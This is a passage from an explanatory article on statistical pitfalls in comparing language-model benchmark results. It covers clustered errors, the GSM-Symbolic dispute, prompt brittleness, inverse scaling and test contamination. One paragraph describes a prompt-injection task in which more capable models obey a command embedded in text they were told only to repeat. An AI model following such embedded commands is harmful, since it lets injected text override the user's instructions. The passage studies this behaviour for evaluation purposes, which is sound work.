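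A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating each group as independent of the others and allowing for correlation within it. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. With an error that large, the whole test is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, it rose from 0.86 points to 1.62. For RACE-H, a school reading exam, it rose by only a tenth.

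Answers to the same question also vary, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Asking each question *K* times and averaging the scores reduces this part of the noise, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within questions / *K*) / *n*

Miller considers a case where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent, so counting 500 questions asked ten times each as 5,000 independent results makes the standard error too small.

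Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero does not solve the problem. The model will then always be right on a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. In Miller's evenly spread case, this triples the variance between questions in the model's chance of being right. A score based on one fixed answer per question is then as noisy as a score based on one random answer, and asking each question again no longer reduces the noise.

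### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

A dispute over school maths problems shows how much these choices affect a conclusion about a gap. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They filled in each template with new values to make 50 variants, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on the originals and the variants.

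Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the median drop was 5.9 points. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers suggested that some original problems had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training.

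The 5,000 variants give precise averages for these templates, but each original score comes from only 100 questions. Its standard error is about 2 points for a model at 95% and 5 points for one at 50%. The revised paper tests for significance by comparing each model's scores on 50 sets of 100 variants with its original score, which it treats as exact. For Gemma 2 9B, the average of the 50 sets has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the 7.9-point drop seems to be 19 standard errors. But the original questions are also just one set of 100, and if the score on them could vary as much as the score on any other set, the drop is only 2.6 standard deviations. For GPT-4o mini, the 3.3-point drop goes from 12 standard errors to 1.6 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce.

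Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They assumed that each model answers every question independently with a fixed probability of success, and tested whether that probability was the same for originals and variants. The difference was not significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the variants, and one, the base version of Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. That improvement may come from a mistake in the published scores, which list 74.6% on the variants for both the base model and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline on the variants.

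They also argued that some variants were harder. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. Its template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 balls, so it cannot produce the original. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the originals and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

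The 21 non-significant results do not show that those models had no drop. With 100 original questions, such a test reliably detects only drops of about 10 points or more for a model that scores in the 80s. It also doesn't take into account that each variant is paired with an original.

In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and her colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a pupil who understands a simple problem will solve it every time, whatever names appear in it. The relevant measure is therefore how often a model that solves the original problem also solves versions with different names. Gemma 2 9B did not always do so, though by their argument it should have.

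The reply is a fair criticism of the model's consistency. But a model may also solve variants whose originals it failed, so inconsistency on individual questions does not show that the variants are harder on average.

A later study used the matching between variants and originals. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models and fitted a separate equation for each:

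logit(chance of a right answer) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + *u*

Here "variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The random effect *u* differs by template, so a hard problem can be hard in all its versions. The coefficient β₁ measures how much harder a variant is than its own original. The researchers refitted the equation up to 2,000 times on random resamples of whole templates and checked whether β₁ stayed on one side of zero. It did so often enough to be significant for eight of the 20 models. If there were no effect, about one would be significant by chance.

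They then tested the eight models with four other prompts. One reworded the worked examples, another put them under fixed headings, and two asked for a Python function that calculates the answer. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of the four prompts. Phi-2, one of the other three, still had a significant change with both ordinary-language prompts but not with the two Python prompts, which suggests that arithmetic was its main difficulty.

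A gap that disappears under a new prompt doesn't always mean the model generalizes better. The two ordinary-language prompts sharply lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, which often returned empty answers.

Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. When they added the size of the numbers to the equation, the variant effect was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic mattered little, because in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions 98.9% of equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a solution has four equations and one wrong equation spoils it, these rates imply a drop of about 2 points, which is some, but far from all, of the model's 7.9-point drop.

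The re-evaluation covers only models of up to 27 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 and 2024, so it supports no conclusion about today's largest models. It does undermine the claim that the decline was general. The evidence from another experiment in the original paper is much stronger. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to each problem, GPT-4o fell from 95% to 63%, a drop large enough to be clear even with 100 questions. Ivanova and her colleagues found a significant drop for all 25 models.

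The original scores also allow a comparison of two generations with 3.8 billion parameters each, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. The gap grew from 4.3 points to 5.9. Noise in the two scores on the 100 originals alone gives this change a standard error of 4.8 points, so an unpaired comparison could easily miss a change of 10 points.

To test such a change, researchers can fit the equation above to both models' results together, adding one term for the newer model and another for the newer model on variants. The coefficient of the second term is the change in the gap on the logit scale.

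### One prompt per generation is not enough

Many benchmark results change with the prompt, as the GSM-Symbolic results did. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They introduced typos, added quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrased the questions. Judges found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the crucial information. Across six multiple-choice tests, the worst alteration of a given kind lowered a model's accuracy by up to 21.6 points on average.

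These alterations make it hard to give one answer when comparing two generations. Llama 3.1 and its successor, Llama 3.3, both have 70-billion-parameter versions. The table shows how many points each of these versions loses under the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Alteration | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and other changes to words or spacing | 7.1 | 7.5 |
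| Special characters around the prompt | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Added personas, phrases or explanations | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Paraphrases | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The newer model's performance drops less with special characters and added text, and slightly more with typos and paraphrases. An evaluator who tried only one kind of alteration could therefore report that the gap had narrowed or widened, depending on which kind. Each figure also comes from the worst of several results, which tends to overstate the drop because the worst result is often partly bad luck.

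Changing the prompt can also change how models rank against each other. A single alteration to the prompt changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Two nearly equal models can swap places after a tiny change in their scores, but the size of the change matters when the claim is that one model beats another by a point or two.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in each model's results between questions the model consistently gets right or wrong and questions it gets right with some wordings and wrong with others. The second group accounted for about half of the variance for most open models and at least a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate that effect from randomness in the answers.

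Adding questions does not remove the noise from the choice of prompt, because one prompt can affect the answers to all of them in the same direction. Suppose that changing the prompt moves each model's gap up or down by about 2 points, independently for the two models. With one prompt per model, the change in the gap then has a standard error of 2.8 points from the prompt alone, however many questions the test has. Combined with the 2.5 points from the 1,000-question example, the total standard error is 3.7 points. Averaging over ten prompts reduces the standard error from the prompt to 0.9 points and the total to 2.6 or less.

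Evaluators should choose a varied set of prompts before seeing any results and use each one with both models on both tests. They can then calculate the change in the gap for each prompt and report the average and the range. Repeatedly resampling the prompts and questions together gives an interval that covers the noise from both. If all the prompts come from one family, such as paraphrases, the result applies only to that family.

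In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests by altering them in several ways at increasing strength. The strength at which a model's accuracy collapsed depended on the kind of alteration. GPT-4o mini failed when extra context surrounded the problem, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled it well. Because the tests come from only 100 problems, a standard error that treats them as 4,473 independent questions would be too small.

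### A gap that is not significant may still be there

A gap can be significant for the older model and not for the newer one even when there is almost no evidence that the gap changed. Suppose the two models from the first example had taken tests of only 150 questions. The older model's 10-point gap would be 2.0 standard errors, just significant, and the newer model's 7-point gap would be 1.8 standard errors, just short of significance. But the 3-point change between them would have a standard error of 6.3 points, more than twice the size of the change.

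Showing that a gap is negligible requires a different test, called an equivalence test. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. They then calculate a 90% interval for the gap, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and call the gap negligible only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test checks each end separately at the 5% level.

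Suppose a newer model scores 90% on the original test and 89% on the shifted one, and the evaluator has set a margin of 3 points either way.

| Questions per test | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Significantly above zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.0 to 6.0 | no | no |
| 1,000 | −1.3 to 3.3 | no | no |
| 5,000 | 0.0 to 2.0 | no | yes |
| 20,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 | yes | yes |

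The measured gap is 1 point in every row. With 200 questions, it is not statistically significant, but the true gap could be as large as 6 points. With 20,000, the gap is almost certainly real but too small to matter. An evaluator who only needs to rule out a large shortfall can ignore the lower end of the interval, because doing better on the shifted test is not a problem.

The evaluator must fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterward it is easy to choose one that the interval fits. A sensible margin depends on the use, so a company that can tolerate three more failures in every hundred tasks might choose 3 points. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) tests whether further training changes how often a model gives safe answers. For each comparison, he reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90%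 interval, so that readers can apply their own margin. He acknowledges that he had not fixed his own 5-point reference margin before taking the measurements.

### Testing a model against itself

A null run compares a model with itself. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise, which an evaluator can use to check whether the calculated intervals are wide enough. For a change in the gap, the evaluator can run the older model twice on both tests, treat the second run as the newer model's, and calculate *D* as usual.

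Kaplan did this for 40 versions and settings of two small models. His test of self-interested behaviour had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and he resampled whole questions so that paraphrases did not count as independent evidence. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. If they had excluded zero in ten cases, the calculation would have been missing a source of noise.

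Such a run measures only the randomness in a model's answers and their scoring, because both runs use the same questions. A model that gives fixed answers will match itself perfectly, however small the test. To include the variation that comes from the choice of questions, the evaluator can split them at random into two halves, keeping variants of the same problem together, and compare the model's gaps on the two halves. For a model that scores 80% and 70% on two tests of 1,000 independent questions each, the difference between those gaps has a standard error of 3.8 points, so chance alone will often make an unchanged model's gap seem to shrink by 3 points from one half to the other.

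## How many models does it take to show a trend?

Claiming that a gap shrinks "with each generation" requires a series of models, and a short series can easily show a steady trend by chance. Suppose three generations have the same true gap, and their measured gaps differ only through random error. Of the six possible orders of three different numbers, one rises steadily and one falls steadily, so noise produces a steady trend one time in three. For *n* models the probability is 2/*n*!, which is one in twelve for four models and one in sixty for five.

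Noise also produces turning points, where a series falls and then rises, or rises and then falls.

| Models | Chance of a steady rise or fall | Chance of exactly one turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 8% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 23% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8% |

Across three models, the gap always shows either a trend or a turning point, and a trend can appear by chance. A larger test doesn't make a chance trend less likely, because more questions shrink the random differences between models but leave their order random. More questions also can't remove the random variation from training each model only once.

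With only three models, a good fit to a straight line is weak evidence of a trend. If the models are evenly spaced and the gaps differ only by normally distributed noise, R² reaches 0.81 or more in 29% of cases. Someone who checks three generations on ten unrelated tests has an 84% chance of finding at least one steadily shrinking gap, even if no gap has changed.

### When larger models did worse

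Inverse scaling is when performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for such tasks, which drew 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. Entrants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then checked the trends on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of one model series. One winning task, Memo Trap, asks models to end a well-known saying with an unusual word. When asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely to choose the familiar "fonder".

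*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then recovered on six tasks (a U-shaped trend) and improved throughout on one.

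The PaLM series has only four models. Four values in random order form a U one time in four, so noise alone would produce two or three U-shapes in 11 tasks. McKenzie and colleagues describe the U as strong on two of the tasks, rounding numbers and judging bets. On three others, including Memo Trap, they note that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones, so a U-shaped curve doesn't mean the largest model has solved the task.

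Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one but leads to the wrong answer. One contest task took ordinary multiple-choice questions and added "not", as in "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Here the distractor task is to recognise that beagles are dogs. The account has three stages:

1. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses.
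2. A medium model links "beagle" to "dog" but misses the "not", so it confidently picks the wrong answer.
3. A large model makes the link and also handles the "not".

The ordinary questions can serve as the original test and the negated ones as the shifted test. Suppose the medium model makes the link on 80% of questions and guesses on the rest, and always ignores the "not". The large model always makes the link and handles the "not" correctly 90% of the time.

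| Model | *a* (%) | *b* (%) | *a* − *b* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Large | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Testing only the first two models would suggest that the gap grows sharply with size, while testing only the last two would suggest that it had nearly closed. Wei and colleagues offer the account as a hypothesis and did not test it directly, but they found that a single worked example in the prompt turned all four remaining inverse trends U-shaped or flat. This fits the account, since an example helps show which task is intended.

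Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the contest's prompt-injection task, a model must repeat or capitalise a sentence and ignore any command inside it. The smallest models could not follow the pattern, but somewhat larger ones could. Beyond roughly 10²¹ training operations, performance declined again because the models had become good enough at following instructions to obey the command in the sentence. McKenzie and colleagues call this inverted-U scaling. The task measures prediction error, so part of the decline could come from greater confidence in wrong answers.

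These results describe models from 2022 and earlier. On one logic task, most of those model series fell from about 100% accuracy to about 0% as they grew. GPT-4, released in 2023, was nearly perfect on that task but scored below chance on Memo Trap. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the 11 tasks. All three stayed above 98% on the logic task, and accuracy on most tasks was flat or rose with longer reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it. The study varied reasoning length, not model size, so it does not extend the earlier curves of accuracy against model size.

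Newer examples of inverse scaling come from other tasks. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable language models make worse forecasts under a score that grades the whole range of predicted outcomes. The trend has not reversed in the largest models. The same outputs show the opposite trend under the Brier score.

### A trade-off that vanished

A small panel of models can also suggest a relationship between two tests that a larger panel does not support. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of how safely AI agents behave. In R-Judge, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. AgentHarm measures how far a model goes in carrying out harmful tasks. Across seven models, those better at recognising harmless records tended to be less safe on AgentHarm. The rank correlation, which compares the models' order on the two tests,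 was −0.64 across those seven models and +0.02 across 18.

With seven models and no real relationship, chance produces a rank correlation at least that far from zero about 14% of the time. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most -0.5. Another correlation, between recognising harmless records and MMLU scores, fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20.

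A trend can also depend on where the series starts and stops. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models that handle both images and text, including eight sizes of InternVL3.5. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, the eight models scored as follows, from smallest to largest:

| Billions of parameters | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 30 | 38 | 241 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
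| Accuracy (%) | 27.6 | 48.3 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 27.6 |

Scores fall steadily from 2 to 8 billion parameters and rise steadily from 8 to 38 billion. With 29 questions, each score has a standard error of about 9 points, which means many of the changes between models could be noise. The last drop is less likely to be noise. The largest model missed ten questions that the 38-billion-parameter model got right, and it answered none correctly that the smaller model had missed.

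### Picking the questions after seeing the scores

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than 5 points on average. Hakim takes the small models' lead on all 115 as a sign of a systematic effect. But Hakim chose those problems because small models led on them, so that lead was guaranteed.

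Small models can outscore large ones on many problems by chance. Suppose ten small models each have a 70% chance of solving any problem and ten large models each have an 80% chance, all independently. The large models are better on every problem, yet the small group will score higher on about 22% of them, or some 320 of 1,485. Real models tend to miss the same problems, so the number expected by chance would differ, but finding 115 such problems is not by itself evidence that small models are better at anything.

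The large group is also narrower than it seems. According to the paper's appendix, it has 11 models, but only four of the 31 models the paper lists have 70 billion parameters or more, and all four are Meta's Llama models. A problem that is hard for Llama models could therefore look hard for large models in general.

Hakim next gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with instructions to be brief, such as solving a maths problem in under 50 words. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models lost about 3 points. Hakim concludes that large models fail these problems by over-elaborating. The large models overtook the small ones by 7.7 points on GSM8K and 15.9 points on MMLU, but the study had selected only 13 GSM8K problems and 11 MMLU problems. On BoolQ, the reading test, the instructions to be brief did not narrow the gap.

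Part of the improvement may come from how the problems were selected. Large models had failed all 115, perhaps partly through bad luck with one prompt, and any new prompt gives them another chance. But if luck explained all of the improvement, the small models' results should have fallen further, because Hakim also selected the problems for being ones the small models had solved. A fair test would choose the problems using half the models and try the instructions on the other half. It would also need a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity, to show how much any change of wording helps. Hakim calls the measured reduction an upper bound, because the large models were chosen partly for their stronger tendency to overthink.

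Saxena and colleagues handle the same difficulty more openly. They compared every pair of models within a family on every type of question and found 375 cases out of 10,434 in which the smaller model led by at least five questions. They warn that their significance tests are exploratory because they picked the cases from the same data. When they retested both models in each case with an instruction to reason step by step, the median lead fell from eight questions to zero. Reasoning may have helped the larger models, but we would also expect this fall if many of the original leads were partly luck.

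Some of the cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one are clearly real. On a jigsaw task, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters got 45 questions right that the 30-billion one missed, while the larger model got 9 right that the smaller one missed. On thirteen types of question, a smaller model also did better in at least three of the four families. This consistency across families is better evidence than the total of 375 cases, though a family with eight models has 28 pairs, which give it many chances to produce a case.

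Sorting questions by their scores can also create curves. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) split MMLU's questions into ten groups by difficulty and plotted the results of 56 models. On the hardest questions, performance fell and then rose with training computation. On the easiest, it rose, fell and rose again. The early fall and early rise roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat and then seemed to jump.

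This is a useful warning that a flat average can hide opposite trends. But Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the same smaller models whose early curves they plotted. The smallest models give every option a similar probability, while somewhat larger ones strongly favor one, right or wrong. Sorting the questions by these results puts confident mistakes among the hard questions and lucky guesses among the easy ones, which would produce some of the early divergence even if the larger models had learned nothing more. Measuring difficulty with one set of models and plotting another would remove this effect.

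### What to put on the horizontal axis

The choice of horizontal axis in a plot of gaps can reverse a trend. Total and active parameter counts differ for mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each piece of text. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that lost to the 4-billion one on jigsaws uses about 3 billion at a time. Its loss is inverse scaling if we plot total parameters, but it is what we would expect if we plot active parameters, because it is then the smaller model. The choice of axis does not explain everything, since the 4-billion model also beat an ordinary 32-billion one by 22 points.

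Training computation takes data into account as well as size. Wu and Lo use the standard approximation

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training text, and *C* the number of arithmetic operations. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has 70 billion, yet their training took nearly the same computation, 546 and 563 zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations). By the formula, Chinchilla trained on about four times as much text. The two models are far apart on a parameter axis and side by side on a computation axis.

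McKenzie and colleagues prefer computation because it predicts performance better, but warn that comparisons between model families can still mislead. The problem is worse across generations because training methods also become more efficient.

Size and computation are best plotted on a logarithmic scale. PaLM's four models have 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On a linear axis, the first three fall in the leftmost 12%, so the slope depends almost entirely on the largest model. On a logarithmic axis, the four are nearly evenly spaced.

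Release date is the natural axis for a claim about generations, as long as the plot connects only models of similar size. The right axis for a claim about effective robustness is *a*.

The variable on the horizontal axis should be something the researcher or developer sets, not something the model's difficulties can change. For example, Gema and colleagues asked models to count two objects in prompts full of irrelevant numbers. In one experiment they requested longer reasoning, and in another they drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but there was no such drop when the researchers requested more reasoning. A confused model may write more, which would make the length partly a symptom of the failure.

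### Why one family is not many data points

Models from one developer usually share training data, methods and sometimes parts of the network, so their results tend to err in the same direction. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and results within a family have a correlation of *r*, an average over all of them is about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent models. Twenty models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as fewer than seven.

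Wang and colleagues check for this by removing one developer at a time and recalculating. Their correlation of +0.02 then ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, so it remains uncertain even with the larger panel. They also resample whole developers instead of single models. After allowing for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The interval around that correlation is about 0.4 to 0.9 using a standard formula that treats the 19 models as independent, but widens to 0.17 to 0.97 when the eight developers are resampled.

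When each family covers several sizes or generations, a better approach is to fit a separate line to each family and check whether the slopes agree. A family whose models all score high then can't create a trend by contributing most of the newer models. If the slopes agree across four developers, that counts as four pieces of evidence, however many models each has released.

### Testing for a turning point

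A straight line can hide a turn completely. Suppose four generations have gaps of 5, 20, 30 and 12 points. The best straight line rises by 3.1 points per generation and predicts a gap of 24.5 for the fifth, although the newest model's gap has just fallen by more than half. The usual alternative is a parabola:

gap = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*²

Here *x* is the generation or the logarithm of size, and the curve turns at *x* = −β₁/(2β₂). The parabola passes within 3.5 points of all four gaps, but a close fit doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. The parabola predicts a gap of −17 for the fifth generation, which would mean the model does far better on the shifted test than on the original.

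A fitted parabola can also show a turn that isn't in the data. Gaps of 30, 18, 12 and 10 points shrink with every model, though more slowly each time, yet the best-fitting parabola reaches its lowest point just before the last model and then rises. A significant β₂ shows only that the trend curves, which doesn't establish that the gap has started to grow.

A stricter test fits one slope to the models before the suspected turn and another to those after it. The turn counts as real only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is larger than its margin of error. The turning point should come from other evidence, such as an earlier series of models. Choosing the lowest point in the data exaggerates both the fall and the rise, because the lowest score is usually low partly by luck.

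A more complicated curve needs more models to test it. Wu and Lo had dozens of models, and they fitted a parabola to the hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy ones, choosing these shapes after seeing the patterns. A fifth-degree polynomial has six coefficients and can pass exactly through the results of any six models of different sizes, so six generations could not show that it was wrong.

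## Has the newer model already seen the test?

A steady trend across many models can still mislead if the newer models trained on more of the test. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises the model's score without improving its skill. The original and shifted tests usually come out at different times, so they can leak into the training data of different generations.

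Tests get into training data in several ways. Developers gather much of their pretraining text from the web, where people post test questions with their answers and papers and forum threads quote them. Programming tests are especially exposed because their answers are part of ordinary software. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test for AI programmers, consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects, and the reference answer to each is the fix that the project adopted. Developers who download a recent copy of a project for training usually get the fix too. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found 79% of these fixes in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models.

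A model can also learn answers during post-training, for example if its developer generates practice problems with a model that has seen the test. Testing a model through a company's online service gives the company the questions. Developers often delete documents that share long runs of words with a known test, but a paraphrase or a translation can get past that filter.

### What a leak does to the gap

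In the first section, *A* and *B* stood for a model's accuracy on an endless supply of new items like those in the original and shifted tests. Suppose a model has memorised a share *q* of the original test, always gets those items right, and knows nothing special about the rest. If the memorised items are neither easier nor harder than the others,

*a* = *A* + *q*(1 − *A*)

and the same formula links *b* to *B*. Let *A* be 80% and *B* 65%. A model that has memorised half of the original test scores 90% on it. If its successor has the same ability but has also memorised about two-thirds of the shifted test, it scores 88% there.

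| | *a* (%) | *b* (%) | *a* − *b* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test has leaked | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Only the original has leaked | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Both have leaked | 90 | 88 | 2 |

If these rows were three model generations, the gap would widen by 10 points and then nearly vanish, even though all three models have the same ability. This order is likely because the original test has usually been public for longer.

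Memorising leaked answers raises a model's score more on the test where it does worse, so the gap narrows even if both tests leak equally. If a share *q* of each test leaks, the gap becomes (1 − *q*)(*A* − *B*), which is 7.5 points in this example when *q* is one half. The error ratio stays at 1.75 because the leak removes the same share of errors from both tests.

A leak of the original test can also change *b* when the shifted test was made by editing the old items. If the edits only rename the characters in a maths problem, the memorised answer is still right, so *b* rises along with *a*. If they change the numbers, the memorised answer is wrong, and a model that relies on it may do worse than if it had never seen the original.

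### Writing a new test

No model has seen the items in a fresh replica of a test, so contamination can affect only the scores on the original. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a replica of GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The models they tested are now old, but their method is still a good example.

The researchers built GSM1k by hiring people to write new problems, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because larger numbers are harder for models.

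They also checked that the new problems were as hard as the old ones. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, and 4.07 old ones. The standard error of that difference is about 0.4 problems, so this check could not reliably detect a modest gap in difficulty. Two early models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets, though both were so weak that little difference could show.

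The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models lost accuracy at almost every size and version, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. For a model that scores 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, so an 8-point drop is clear but a drop of 2 or 3 points could be noise.

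To see whether memorising explained the drops, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability and lost almost nothing, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a maths model, lost a lot without assigning the text an especially high probability. It learned from synthetic data about solution steps, which may have exposed it to the reasoning but not the questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected similar problems or released whichever version did best on GSM8K.

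The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above supports their point, since memorising half of the test adds only 2.5 points when *A* is 95%. A small drop on a fresh replica is therefore weak evidence that a strong model never saw the original.

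Also, a replica can serve as an unseen test only for models trained before its release. The researchers kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, address this by collecting new programming tasks continuously. Their software finds bugs that developers have recently fixed on the code-sharing site GitHub and turns each one into a task with automatic tests. They ran every model five times with the same simple harness. Two successive releases of DeepSeek-V3 show how a gap can widen:

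| Release | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Tasks from January 2025 (%) | Tasks from March and April 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 35.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| March 2025 | 39.7 | 21.7 | 21.3 |

The newer release gained 4.5 points on the public test but nothing on the tasks from March and April, so the gap grew from 13.3 to 18.4 points. We would expect this if the newer release had seen more of SWE-bench Verified, or if its developers had trained it on similar tasks. But on the January tasks the gap grew much less, from 16.1 to 18.0 points, and each of the two recent sets has little more than 100 tasks. On the March and April tasks, the gap shrank from 6.9 points for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 3.8 for the later Llama 4 Maverick.

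The size of these gaps is also a poor measure of contamination. People checked every task in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but some of the automatically collected tasks may be unclear or impossible to solve from the description, which would lower *b* for every model.

### Getting a model to recite the test

A more direct check is to see whether a model will write out the test. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, did this with base models, which have finished pretraining but not yet had post-training. Given some text, a base model continues it in the same style. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a test, then let it keep writing after its answer until it reached a length limit. If the model has memorised the test, it may go on to write the real questions, whereas if it has learned only the format, it will make up new ones.

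An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all the answer options and the correct answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but paraphrases did not count. On programming problems, the model had to reproduce the test's own solution, so a different working program did not count. Items already in the prompt didn't count either.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, compared with 5.1% for Tencent's base model, 4.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 base model and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, ERNIE reproduced 96.3%, MiMo 73.8%, DeepSeek 9.1% and Tencent's model 6.7%. ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem.

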